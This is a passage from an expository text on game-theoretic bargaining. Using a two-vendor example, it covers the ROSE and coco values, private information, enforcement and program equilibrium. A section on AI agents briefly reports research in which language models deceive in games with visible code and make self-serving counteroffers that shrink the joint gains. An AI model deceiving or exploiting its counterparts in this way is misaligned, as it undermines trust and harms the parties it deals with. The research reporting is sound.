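A simpler game shows why. Agent 2 can either go to the airport, which gives (100, 80), or press a button, which gives (80, 100). Agent 1 gets at least 80 either way, Agent 2 can guarantee itself 100, and the largest total is 180. The first two conditions therefore require (80, 100).

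Now let Agent 2 destroy any amount of either agent's payoff, with no other effect on payoffs. By the last condition, the answer stays the same. We can then add the two beach options, (50, 100) and (10, 100), which are redundant because Agent 2 could already produce these payoffs by pressing the button and destroying 30 or 70 of Agent 1's payoff.

Finally, removing the button and the unlimited power to destroy leaves the original three options. Agent 2 has lost options, so it cannot get more than 100. But it can still guarantee itself 100 at the beach, so it gets exactly that. The largest total is still 180, which leaves 80 for Agent 1.

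This result also shows why monotonicity in actions, the requirement that neither agent ever benefits from losing an option, has to be dropped. No rule can satisfy it along with the five conditions. In the lawn example, if only Agent 1's sprinkler works, the five conditions give Agent 1 a payoff of 1, which is what it would get by watering for its own sake, and give Agent 2 a payoff of 5. If only Agent 2's sprinkler works, the payoffs are reversed. When both sprinklers work, the agents have 6 to share, so at least one of them gets no more than 3 and would get 5 if its sprinkler stopped working.

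Kalai and Kalai's warning about neighbours who break their own sprinklers therefore applies to the ROSE value. An agent can gain under the ROSE value by disabling something useful, just as it can gain under the coco value by building a weapon.

### When both agents can act

To extend the rule to two active agents, let e1 be the most that Agent 1 could keep if it committed to a strategy first and then paid Agent 2 just enough to cooperate:

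e1 = max over Agent 1's strategies of (largest total given that strategy − Agent 2's best payoff against it).

Define e2 in the same way for Agent 2. If s is the largest total in the whole game, the ROSE value is

((s + e1 − e2)/2, (s + e2 − e1)/2).

The strategies may be mixed, in which case the other agent knows the probabilities but not which action they will produce.

In the vendors game, Agent 1's best commitment is the beach, which gives e1 = 180 − 100 = 80. Committing to the airport would give only 240 − 200 = 40. Agent 2's best commitment is also the beach. The largest total is then 240, and Agent 1's best payoff is 50, so e2 = 240 − 50 = 190. With s = 240, the ROSE value is (65, 175).

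We can also think of this as tossing a coin to decide who commits first. If Agent 1 commits first, it can secure $80. The sellers still do best by playing AB, so Agent 2 pays Agent 1 enough to bring its total to $80 and keeps $160. If Agent 2 commits first, it goes to the beach and pays Agent 1 $10 to stay at the airport, which gives (50, 190). The average of (80, 160) and (50, 190) is (65, 175).

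The destructive option does not change the result of this calculation. If Agent 2 commits to using it, the largest total falls from $240 to $200 and Agent 1's best payoff falls from $50 to $10, so the difference is still $190. The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | No destructive option | Destruction is free | Destruction costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 95, 145 | 75, 165 | 90, 150 |
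| Surplus over maximin payoffs | 95, 145 | 75, 165 | 75, 165 |
| Correlated equilibrium as fallback | 95, 145 | from 75, 165 to 95, 145 | 95, 145 |
| ROSE value | 65, 175 | 65, 175 | 65, 175 |

A solution that resists threats does not necessarily favour the weaker agent. The ROSE value gives Agent 1 $30 less than the coco value of the original game, and $10 less than the coco value when Agent 2 can destroy for free. Agent 1 would prefer the ROSE value to the coco value only if Agent 2 could destroy more than $60 a day.

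This is because Agent 1's bargaining power also comes largely from the harm it can do. By moving from the airport to the beach, Agent 1 gains $10 and costs Agent 2 $100. When Agent 2 commits first, the ROSE value compensates Agent 1 for the $10 but gives it nothing for sparing Agent 2 the $100 loss.

### Limits of the ROSE value

The ROSE value resists only threats that do the same harm whatever the victim does. Suppose Agent 2 can destroy $40 of Agent 1's payoff only if Agent 1 also comes to the beach. If Agent 2 commits to doing so, Agent 1 prefers the airport, where it earns $40, so Agent 2 no longer has to pay it $10 to go there. This raises e2 from 190 to 200 and moves the ROSE value to (60, 180).

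However, Agent 2 still gains only $5 even if it can do far more than $40 of harm. Under the coco value, this conditional threat would bring Agent 2 $20, and a more destructive version up to $55. Diffractor argues that under the ROSE value, the gain from a threat is proportional to what the threatener would get from carrying it out, not to the harm it would do. One reader saw nothing wrong with this, arguing that an agent that finds an action worth $10 to itself should get $10 for not taking it. Diffractor later reported a candidate rule that avoids conditional threats, but described it as unfinished.

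The theory behind the ROSE value is also less complete than Kalai and Kalai's. The uniqueness proof for the one-sided case is clear, but Diffractor was not satisfied with the axioms needed to extend it to two active agents. Diffractor also has not derived the rule from more basic assumptions about how agents behave. The ROSE value is forum research that has not been peer-reviewed, while Kalai and Kalai published their theory in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

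Without side payments, the agents can use Harsanyi and Shapley's weights with the ROSE formula instead of the coco formula. In the vendors game, weights of 2 and 1 give (70, 140), with or without the unconditional destructive option. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so the agents may disagree about which to aim for. Diffractor suggests they bargain again over these solutions and expects each round to narrow the gap, but has not proved this. A reader asked what would stop a stubborn agent from using threats to force the solution it prefers.

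Another reader objected with the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away, and doesn't care which. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays next to nothing, however much the bread is worth to them, and the baker cannot recover the cost of the ingredients. The same reader noted that the two could agree on a price before baking, but if the ingredients cost $1, the customer would then pay only about $1.01. The coco value would split the benefit equally, because the baker loses nothing by throwing the bread away and depriving the customer of it. Refusing to help for free looks the same as threatening harm in a payoff table, so a rule that gives the extortionist nothing also gives the baker nothing.

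## Can the target be reached when the agents hold private information?

The calculations so far assume that both sellers know the whole payoff table. Suppose only Agent 2 knows its profit margin, and Agent 1 has to rely on Agent 2's report. If Agent 2 reports a margin of m dollars, with m between 1 and 4, the coco value requires it to pay Agent 1 $(5 + 25m) a day. Its true margin is $2, so an honest report gives the usual payment of $55. If it reports just over $1, the payment falls to about $30, and Agent 2 keeps about $170 instead of $145.

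Agent 2 should not make the lie any bigger. If it claims a margin of 90 cents, BA appears to be the best plan, so Agent 2 has to go to the airport and ends with only $109.50.

Agent 1 can also gain by lying, though not as much. If it claims a margin just under $2 while Agent 2 is honest, the payment rises from $55 to almost $60. Neither lie changes the plan by itself. But if both agents lie, BA looks best based on their reports, with Agent 1 paying Agent 2 about $55. Their real payoffs are then about (45, 135), which is less for each than if both had been honest.

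Some rules are less vulnerable to this lie. Without side payments, the Nash solution is a coin toss between AB and BA regardless of the margin Agent 2 reports, because the margin changes only the scale of its payoffs. Agent 2 could still lie about its fallback. If it claimed it would earn an extra $40 a day without an agreement, the Nash solution would move from (70, 140) to (60, 160).

### The coco value with private information

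Agents may also have private information about the world. Kalai and Kalai extend the coco value to *Bayesian games*, in which each agent receives a private signal before it acts and both know the probability of each combination of signals and payoffs. A joint plan now specifies a pair of actions for every pair of signals.

Let T be the largest total payoff the agents could achieve on average if they shared their signals honestly. Now suppose they keep their signals secret and play a zero-sum game in which Agent 1 receives half the difference between their original payoffs (Agent 1's minus Agent 2's). Let V be the minimax value of this game to Agent 1. The Bayesian coco value gives Agent 1 T/2 + V and Agent 2 T/2 − V.

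In the weather version of the vendors game, sun and clouds are equally likely, and only Agent 1 knows which to expect.

| Cell | Payoffs if sunny | Payoffs if cloudy | Half of Agent 1's lead: sunny, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 20, 40 | 20, 40 | −10, −10 |
| AB | 40, 400 | 40, 0 | −180, 20 |
| BA | 200, 80 | 0, 80 | 60, −40 |
| BB | 100, 200 | 0, 0 | −50, 0 |

The best joint plan is AB on sunny days, for a total of $440, and BA on cloudy days, for $80. The average, T, is $260.

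In the contest over the lead, Agent 1's best choice is the beach if it is sunny and the airport if it is cloudy, whatever Agent 2 does. Agent 2 cannot adjust to the weather. If it always goes to the airport, V is (60 − 10)/2 = 25, and if it always goes to the beach, V is (−50 + 20)/2 = −15. Agent 2 therefore chooses the beach, and the coco value is (130 − 15, 130 + 15) = (115, 145).

If both sellers know the weather, the value is (100, 160), so Agent 1 would lose $15 on average by announcing the weather before the sellers agreed on terms. But the sellers can earn the full $260 only if Agent 1's information affects where Agent 2 goes.

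### An agreement made before the signals arrive

Suppose the sellers agree that Agent 1 will report the weather, that they will follow the best plan for that report, and that Agent 2 will pay a fixed $95 a day. If Agent 1 is honest, their average payoffs are (115, 145). But Agent 1 would lie every day, reporting clouds on sunny days to get the crowded beach to itself and sun on cloudy days to get the airport.

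Kalai and Kalai's *ex-ante protocol*, an agreement made before any signals arrive, replaces the fixed payment with equal sharing:

1. Each seller decides whether to join. If either refuses, they play the ordinary game and keep what they earn.
2. Agent 1 learns the weather and reports it, truthfully or not.
3. The sellers must follow the plan for the reported weather.
4. Both sellers and the arbitrator observe the earnings. A side payment then gives each seller half of the total, minus $15 for Agent 1 and plus $15 for Agent 2.

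The table shows Agent 1's payoff under each scheme.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, sunny | 135 | 295 |
| Fixed payment, cloudy | 95 | 135 |
| Equal sharing, sunny | 205 | 125 |
| Equal sharing, cloudy | 25 | 5 |

Under equal sharing, Agent 1 can raise its own payoff only by raising the total, and a false report lowers the total. The sellers fix the $15 adjustment in advance, so it does not affect Agent 1's incentive to report truthfully.

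Each seller also has a reason to join if it expects the other to. If Agent 1 refused, Agent 2 would go to the beach and Agent 1 could earn only $70 on average. If Agent 2 refused, it could earn at most $100.

The protocol works only if *realised payoffs*, what the sellers actually earn, are observable. Agent 2 would gain 50 cents for each dollar of takings it could hide. The sellers also need to agree on the probabilities, because the adjustment depends on them. If the chance of sun were 60% instead of 50%, the adjustment would be $22 instead of $15. Kalai and Kalai count this dependence as a defect, citing the economist Robert Wilson's advice that a mechanism's rules should not depend on such probabilities.

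Whether Agent 1 joins the protocol also depends on when it learns the weather. On a cloudy day, it receives $25 under the protocol but could earn $40 at the airport by itself, so it would refuse to join if it already knew the day was cloudy.

### An agreement made after the signals arrive

Kalai and Kalai's *interim protocol* is for agents who already have their signals when they decide whether to cooperate:

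1. Each seller answers yes or no to joining, and commits to a fallback location. A seller that answers yes puts its fallback and a report of its signal in sealed envelopes.
2. If either seller answers no, both go to their fallback locations and keep what they earn. Any signal reports stay sealed.
3. If both answer yes, they open the envelopes, choose where to sell, and observe their earnings. They also learn what every other pair of locations would have earned.
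4. Each seller receives half of the actual total, plus or minus half of the difference that their fallbacks would have produced.

On a sunny day, both sellers name the beach as their fallback, where Agent 2 would have earned $100 more than Agent 1. They play AB instead and together earn $440, so Agent 1 receives 220 − 50 = $170 and Agent 2 receives $270. On a cloudy day, Agent 1's fallback is the airport and Agent 2's is the beach, and Agent 1 would have earned $40 more than Agent 2. They play BA instead and together earn $80, so Agent 1 receives 40 + 20 = $60 and Agent 2 receives $20. The averages are again $115 and $145. Agent 1 now prefers to join in both kinds of weather, since refusing would give it $100 on a sunny day and $40 on a cloudy one.

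The protocol separates competition from cooperation. The fallbacks determine only the adjustment, and the sellers commit to them before anyone opens a signal report. A report can then affect only the total, which both sellers want to maximize. The adjustment comes from the fallbacks and the day's real conditions, so nobody has to compute it from probabilities.

The same procedure would stop Agent 2 from gaining by understating its margin. The final payment depends on what it really earned from its customers, so claiming a margin of $1 would not reduce the $55 it owes.

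This requires a stronger assumption about what the sellers can observe. On a sunny day they never visit the beach together, yet they need to know what they would have earned if they had. In many games nobody could find this out. Kalai and Kalai point out that these sellers can, because under either efficient plan one seller is at each location. If the sellers know the ratio of their margins, they can work out the number of customers at both places from their earnings.

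Another of Kalai and Kalai's examples does not need hypothetical payoffs. Two wrestlers will compete for a $1,000 prize, and they can share a $500 bonus if they put on a choreographed show instead of a real fight. They disagree about who would win a real fight. They can settle this with a private practice match, then perform the show and arrange a payment that leaves the winner of the practice match with $1,250 and the loser with $250. If the practice match is as good a test as a real fight, this gives each wrestler their coco value on average.

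### Why refusing remains an equilibrium

The interim protocol does not guarantee cooperation. If Agent 2 answers no, Agent 1's answer makes no difference, so Agent 1 may as well answer no too. Kalai and Kalai prove that for every Nash equilibrium of the original game, the protocol has an equilibrium in which both agents refuse and then play the original one. In the weather game, both sellers can refuse and earn (70, 100) on average, although joining would give them (115, 145).

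Even sellers who both join can end up with less than the coco value. In the original vendors game, where both know all the payoffs, suppose each expects the other to follow BA. If either moved alone, the total would fall, so neither wants to change its plan. They receive (65, 115), each $30 less than under AB. Kalai and Kalai prove that in every equilibrium where both agents join, both fall short of their coco values by the same amount, which may be zero. Letting the sellers discuss their plan after opening the envelopes would help them find AB.

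Whether refusal is a mistake to eliminate depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, joining and cooperating is a dominant strategy, so refusal is hard to justify. But Kalai and Kalai think refusal could be reasonable in the lawn example if one neighbour owns the lawn.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The protocols may seem to conflict with a famous impossibility result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

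- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Both parties are willing to take part once they know their own valuations.
- The parties' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.
- No outsider provides a subsidy.

The proof only needs to consider honest reporting because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both parties for their valuations and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, it could have gained by changing its strategy in the original game.

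Now suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If trade is efficient, a buyer with valuation v gets the item with probability v/100. A buyer whose valuation is $1 higher could imitate this buyer, making the same average payment for the same chance of getting an item worth $1 more to it. To prevent this, the procedure must give it an average gain at least v/100 dollars larger than the first buyer's. Adding up these increases from a valuation of zero shows that a buyer with valuation v must gain at least v²/200 dollars, which averages $16.67 over all buyers.

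By the same argument, the seller must also gain $16.67 on average. Together the two agents need $33.33, but efficient trade produces only $16.67 on average, so someone else would have to contribute the other $16.67.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under the best possible procedure in this case, the parties trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. One way to achieve this is to have each party name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a valuation of $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a valuation of $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. Over all possible valuations, the parties still achieve about 84% of the available gains.

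The theorem does not apply to Kalai and Kalai's mechanism because its payments can depend on what the agents later observe as well as on what they report. In their example, the manufacturer now privately knows the production cost, and the distributor privately knows the sales revenue. Both report their figures, and they go ahead if the reported revenue is at least the reported cost. Afterwards they check the real figures and split the profit equally.

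A distributor with an extra dollar of revenue can no longer keep that dollar by pretending to have less. Honest reporting therefore no longer requires the trade to produce extra gains. If costs and revenues have the same range as the valuations above, each party receives $8.33 on average and no profitable trade fails. Only the actual cost and revenue need to be audited. Kalai and Kalai admit that even this can be difficult for accountants, and that their theory does not cover a person's private enjoyment of a work of art or an agent's hidden lack of effort.

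Changing other assumptions can also avoid the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that achieves honest reporting and efficiency without a subsidy, but sometimes a party that knows its own preferences expects to lose by taking part. Agents who sign before learning their valuations could accept that risk. The theorem can also fail when there are gaps between possible valuations. If the seller's valuation is $1 or $4 and the buyer's is $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is linear in money and find that efficient trade is possible if utilities don't respond too strongly to private information.

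### Without transferable utility

Two older theories extend the Nash solution to private information without assuming transferable utility. Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972) takes the consequences of disagreement as fixed. It calls each possible state of an agent's private information a *type*, and its solution maximises the product of the expected gains of every type of both agents, with each type weighted by its probability. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) proposes a different solution, which is efficient and equitable on a "virtual" utility scale that accounts for each type's incentive to imitate another.

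de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, compare the solutions on a case where the private information eventually becomes public. A laptop maker and a chip supplier will share a profit of $9 million to $15 million. The size depends on whether each has old or new parts, which only it knows for now. The laptop maker is risk-neutral and the supplier is risk-averse.

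The ordinary Nash solution, applied once all the facts are known, would give the supplier $3 million to $5 million. Even after learning which chip it has, the supplier would face a risk that the laptop maker could bear at no cost to itself. Harsanyi and Selten's solution removes this risk by always paying the supplier $4 million. Myerson's solution also removes it, paying $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one, regardless of the laptop maker's parts. In de Clippel and colleagues' negotiation model, efficient agreements approach Myerson's solution as the risk of a breakdown becomes small.

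Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, shows that the variable-threats version of Myerson's approach gives the same average payoffs as the coco value if agents can make side payments and verify each other's types when they carry out the agreement. If they cannot verify types, only Myerson's version accounts for their incentives to lie, and the best agreement under which they report honestly may fall short of the largest total payoff. Pęski (2024) writes that bargaining with private information still lacks "a full and satisfactory solution".

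### Making AI agents' payoffs observable

Payoffs are easiest to verify when they are money and auditors can check the principals' accounts. An AI agent's objective is harder to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) similarly distinguishes promises that an observer can check by watching the game from agreements to give a representative a particular utility function. It argues that checking such an agreement seems to require a high degree of transparency about how the representative makes decisions. By the same reasoning, a log could show that Agent 2 sold 100 items at the beach, but not how much the profit counts toward its objective.

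Agents could reveal more of their private information if their code were open to inspection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which agents sustain efficient outcomes by disclosing private information only under certain conditions. It also cites evidence that cooperation can be unstable even under full transparency, and that language models both cooperate and deceive in games with visible code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical for agents.

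Even accurate disclosure is risky, because the other agent may exploit the information. *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that this risk is especially serious with AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale, and that even non-disclosure agreements designed for them have problems with compliance and leaks. Kalai and Kalai's interim protocol limits exploitation within a single deal, because the agents commit to their fallbacks before they see each other's signals. But if an audit reveals Agent 2's margin, Agent 1 can use that knowledge the next time they negotiate.

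Disclosure before bargaining can also reduce total gains. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents trade two resources and told each to maximise its own gains. Each agent knew either how the other ranked the resources or the other's exact valuations. Compared with rankings, exact valuations raised the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86% of the maximum, but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol agents also made more counteroffers that increased their own gain while reducing the total.

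Erdogan and colleagues describe an alternative in which a mediator receives the exact valuations and constructs an agreement without passing them on. This would hide Agent 2's margin from Agent 1, but Agent 2 could still understate it to the mediator unless the mediator could check Agent 2's earnings afterwards.

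## What makes the two agents keep to the agreement?

A bargaining rule selects a target, such as AB with a payment of $55, but does not give the sellers a reason to carry it out. At AB, Agent 1 can gain $10 by moving its cart to the beach. At BA, Agent 2 can gain $20 the same way. So far we have mostly assumed a binding agreement. Without one, the sellers need something that makes a breach unprofitable. This could be the loss of future business, a promise of payment that a court will enforce, or a commitment by each seller that depends on the other's.

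### Repeated play

Suppose the sellers meet every day, with no fixed last day, and agree that after any breach both will go to the beach forever. The threat is credible because the beach is each seller's best choice whatever the other does. After a breach, they earn (50, 100) a day.

First, let them alternate between AB and BA without payments. On an AB day, Agent 1 can keep the agreement, which earns it $40 today, $100 tomorrow, and so on in the same pattern. If it goes to the beach instead, it earns $50 today and every day after. Both streams repeat every two days, so we only need to compare one two-day block, with tomorrow's income multiplied by the discount factor δ. Agent 1 keeps the agreement if

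40 + 100δ ≥ 50 + 50δ,

which means that δ is at least 0.2. Agent 2's temptation comes on BA days. It keeps the agreement if 80 + 200δ ≥ 100 + 100δ, which also requires a δ of at least 0.2. On its other days, each seller has the beach to itself and no reason to move.

Alternating favors whichever seller has the beach first, because impatient sellers value earlier days more, so the agreement is not worth exactly (70, 140) to them. If they start with AB and δ is 0.2, Agent 1 values its income at $50 a day, so it gains nothing from the agreement, and Agent 2 values its income at $180 a day. With a δ of 0.9, the figures are $68.40 and $143.20. Tossing a coin once to decide who starts restores expected values of (70, 140). Tossing a coin every morning would too, but it needs a δ of at least 1/3, because a bad day is no longer always followed by a good one.

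### When to pay

Suppose the sellers play AB every day and Agent 2 pays $55, for payoffs of (95, 145). As before, if either agent breaks the agreement, both go to the beach every day from then on. If an agent loses L dollars a day starting tomorrow, the present value of its loss is L × (δ + δ² + …) = δL/(1 − δ).

If Agent 2 pays in the evening, Agent 1 has already spent the day at the airport by then. Agent 2 can save $55 by not paying, but its income then falls from $145 to $100 a day. Agent 2 therefore pays if 55 ≤ 45δ/(1 − δ), which requires δ ≥ 0.55.

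If Agent 2 pays in the morning, Agent 1 can cheat by keeping the money and going to the beach. This gains it $10 today but lowers its later income from $95 to $50 a day. It stays at the airport if 10 ≤ 45δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of only 2/11, or about 0.18, is enough. Agent 2 needs no patience, because if it fails to pay, Agent 1 goes to the beach that same morning.

The timing of the payment matters because whichever agent acts last is tempted to cheat. Agent 2 can save the whole payment by cheating if it pays afterwards, while Agent 1 can gain only the $10 difference between the beach and the airport if it is paid in advance. For a payment of p dollars, the same calculation gives a minimum discount factor of p/100 if Agent 2 pays afterwards and 10/p if it pays in advance, so the best timing depends on the target.

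| Payment | Payoffs | Minimum δ, paying after | Minimum δ, paying before |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (ROSE value) | 65, 175 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| $55 (coco value) | 95, 145 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| $80 (equal incomes) | 120, 120 | 0.80 | 0.125 |

A small payment is easier to enforce afterwards, because Agent 2 has little to gain by withholding it and Agent 1 has little to lose by ending the arrangement. The sellers can also split the payment. If Agent 2 pays $50 in the morning and $5 in the evening, each seller can gain only $5 by cheating, and a δ of 0.1 is enough. An escrow service could remove the need for future dealings. It would hold the $55 during the day and release it if Agent 1 stayed at the airport, though it would need a way to check where Agent 1 had been.

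The discount factor can also represent the chance that the arrangement continues. If the sellers are perfectly patient but the airport has a 50% chance each day of closing for good, δ is effectively 0.5. Alternation and payment in advance still work, but paying the whole $55 afterwards does not.

A known last day is a more serious problem. Both sellers will go to the beach on that day, so they have nothing to lose by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first day. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) shows that even a very small chance that the players' payoffs are not the ordinary ones can prevent this. Players in a long but finite game can then come close to any individually rational payoffs.

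Its main theorem is that in a game without an end, two sufficiently patient players can sustain any individually rational payoffs in an equilibrium where carrying out the threats is also in their interest. In the vendors game, these include the payoffs from every lottery between AB and BA that gives both sellers more than BB.

### Computing strategies that support a target

In larger games, finding suitable threats takes more work. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, give a fast general method for two agents who care only about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds. In outline, it works as follows:

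1. Solve a linear program for each agent to find the lowest payoff the other can hold it to, and the strategy that does so. In the vendors game, these payoffs are $50 and $100, and the strategy is the beach.
2. Choose a target that gives both agents more than these amounts. An efficient target is either a single cell or a mixture of two, so the algorithm only has to check pairs of cells. For the Nash solution, it finds the point halfway between AB and BA.
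3. Turn the mixture into a cycle. For the Nash solution, the sellers alternate. For the egalitarian solution, they play AB on seven days out of every 18 and BA on the other 11.
4. After a breach, punish the offender for enough rounds to make repeated breaches unprofitable, then return to the cycle.

One day of punishment is enough to deter the alternating sellers from cheating. Suppose Agent 1 goes to the beach whenever it should be at the airport. It then earns $50 on the day of the breach, $50 on the punishment day, and $100 when the sellers return to BA. It averages $66.70 a day, less than the $70 it would get by cooperating. If Agent 2 cheated in the same way, its average would fall from $140 to $133.30.

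Each agent's strategy is a *finite-state machine*, a small set of states with an action for each and rules for moving between them. The alternating sellers need only three states: AB, BA and punishment. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find an equilibrium of a game played once. Repetition makes the problem easier because the agents can choose a target first and then construct threats to support it.

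### Promises of payment

If the sellers will meet only once, they could instead make promises that a court will enforce. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining is costless and property rights are clear, people affected by each other's actions should reach an efficient outcome by contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) tested this idea in a two-stage model. The players first make simultaneous binding offers to each other of the form "if these actions occur, I will pay you this amount". They then see all the offers and choose their actions freely.

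Jackson and Wilkie found that the outcome can be inefficient even when all players know all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing. Each player designs its offers to steer the game to its own advantage, which may not produce the largest total payoff.

In the vendors game, if only Agent 2 could make promises, it would offer Agent 1 just over $10 for AB. Agent 1 would go to the airport, and Agent 2 would keep almost $190. If only Agent 1 could make promises, it would offer Agent 2 just over $20 for BA and keep almost $80. We used these two amounts, $190 and $80, to calculate the ROSE value.

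When both agents can make promises, Agent 1 doesn't have to settle for less than $80, and Agent 2 doesn't have to settle for less than $190. If Agent 2 offers to pay for AB, Agent 1 can promise to hand the money back, which cancels the offer and leaves Agent 1 free to add its own offer for BA. Agent 2 can cancel Agent 1's promises in the same way. A stable pair of promises would therefore have to give the agents at least $270 in total, but they can earn at most $240 together, so no such pair exists. They might randomise over their promises so that neither knows exactly what to cancel, but then they have no settled agreement to rely on.

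The coco value fails this test. If Agent 2 promises $55 for AB, it would rather have promised $11. If Agent 1 expects an offer of $11, it would rather cancel that offer and pay for BA, which lowers the total to $180.

This problem can also arise in symmetric games. In an example from Jackson and Wilkie, two players can each contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. One player can offer the other slightly more than 1 to contribute alone. The player making the offer then keeps almost 3, more than the 2 it gets when both contribute, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

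In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma from the first section, promises can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium if each agent promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. An agent who alone could make promises would get at most 8, for example by defecting and paying the other 4 to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives it 10, so it would gain nothing by doing this.

Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that a game already has. They suggest that where promises fail, we should expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on the contracts people may write, agents who hold bonds, or binding decisions by a third party.

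### Limits on promises

A simple limit on the size of promises can make an agreement stable without making it efficient. Suppose no seller may promise more than $1,000 for any outcome. Agent 1 promises to pay Agent 2 $1,000 if AB occurs, and just over $20 if BA occurs. The first promise makes the airport so costly for Agent 1 that no offer Agent 2 is allowed to make could bring it there. Agent 2's best response is to go to the airport itself, which gives payoffs of about (80, 100), a total of $180. Agent 2 could use the same kind of promise to commit itself to the beach, which would give about (50, 190). Both outcomes are equilibria to within a cent, but only the second yields the full $240.

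*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) finds a similar pair of outcomes when the players have learning algorithms play for them. Each player decides what its algorithm will pay the other for each outcome, up to a limit. The algorithms then play the game repeatedly and learn from the results. In the long run, each does at least as well as it could have with any single fixed action.

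In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma that Kolumbus and colleagues study, the algorithms learn to defect if nobody pays, and each player gets 1/3. With payments, there are two approximate equilibria, one with a total payoff of 2 and one with a total of 1, depending on who pays whom. The researchers prove that in two-player games, neither player is worse off with equilibrium payments than without payments. They also find that in a broad class of games at least one player gains by starting to pay, so play without payments is unlikely to last. But these results do not ensure that the players reach the largest total payoff or share the gains in any particular way.

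*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) goes further by letting the players build up their promises in rounds. In each round, they can add only a small, capped amount, and the process continues only if everyone agrees. A player who sees the other steering towards a bad outcome can end the process before the promises have changed the game much.

The procedure can start from almost any Nash equilibrium and achieve any division of the largest total that makes every player better off than in that equilibrium. The vendors start from BB, so they can divide the $240 in any way that gives Agent 1 more than $50 and Agent 2 more than $100. They can therefore make the coco value, the ROSE value or a payment of $11 stable. The procedure removes Jackson and Wilkie's inefficiency, but it doesn't determine how much Agent 2 should pay.

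Promises can also backfire when one player has private information. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies a sender who has information and a receiver who chooses an action. In one example, the players always achieve a total payoff of 6 if neither can commit to payments. If both can, there is also an equilibrium with a lower total, because the receiver's commitment makes the sender's other options less attractive. The loss comes entirely from the receiver choosing the wrong action in one state of the world.

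### Commitments that depend on each other

Promises of payment leave the agents free to choose their actions, but the agents can go further and hand over that choice. Suppose each seller may authorise a mediator to place its cart. If both do, the mediator tosses a coin between AB and BA. If only one does, the mediator sends that seller to the beach. When Agent 2 joins, Agent 1 can expect $70 by joining too and at most $50 by staying out. When Agent 1 joins, the figures for Agent 2 are $140 and $100. If the other seller stays out, a seller loses nothing by joining, because the mediator sends it to the beach, where it would have gone anyway.

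For software agents, the program games from the first section can replace the mediator. Each seller's program carries out the plan if its text matches the other program's text, and otherwise chooses the beach.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) extends this to any finite game. Each program contains, for each opponent, a strategy that holds that opponent to the lowest payoff the other players can force on it. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs use this strategy against that player. Players can therefore threaten punishment in a game they play only once, as they could in a repeated game.

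Comparing texts is fragile. If Agent 2's programmer adds a blank line, the programs no longer match and both sellers go to the beach, even though the program still does the same thing. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) instead has a program simulate its opponent. With a small probability, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting action. The small chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that this approach treats programs with the same behavior alike, however they are written.

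Copying the opponent's action works in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents should cooperate, but in the vendors game it would put both sellers in the same place. Agent 1's program has to check whether Agent 2's program does its part in a particular plan, so the programmers must choose the plan before they can write the check.

Commitments that depend on each other can also be contradictory. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids such contradictions by making each commitment depend on the other's text, not on the action it produces, and by requiring every pair of texts to give a definite result.

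They also deal with a limitation of Tennenholtz's theorem, which covers only payoffs that the agents can reach by randomising independently. If the two sellers must randomise independently and want equal numbers of customers, their best option is for each to go to the airport with probability 2/7. They then earn only about (55.70, 111.40), because they sometimes end up in the same place. With a shared coin, they could earn (70, 140).

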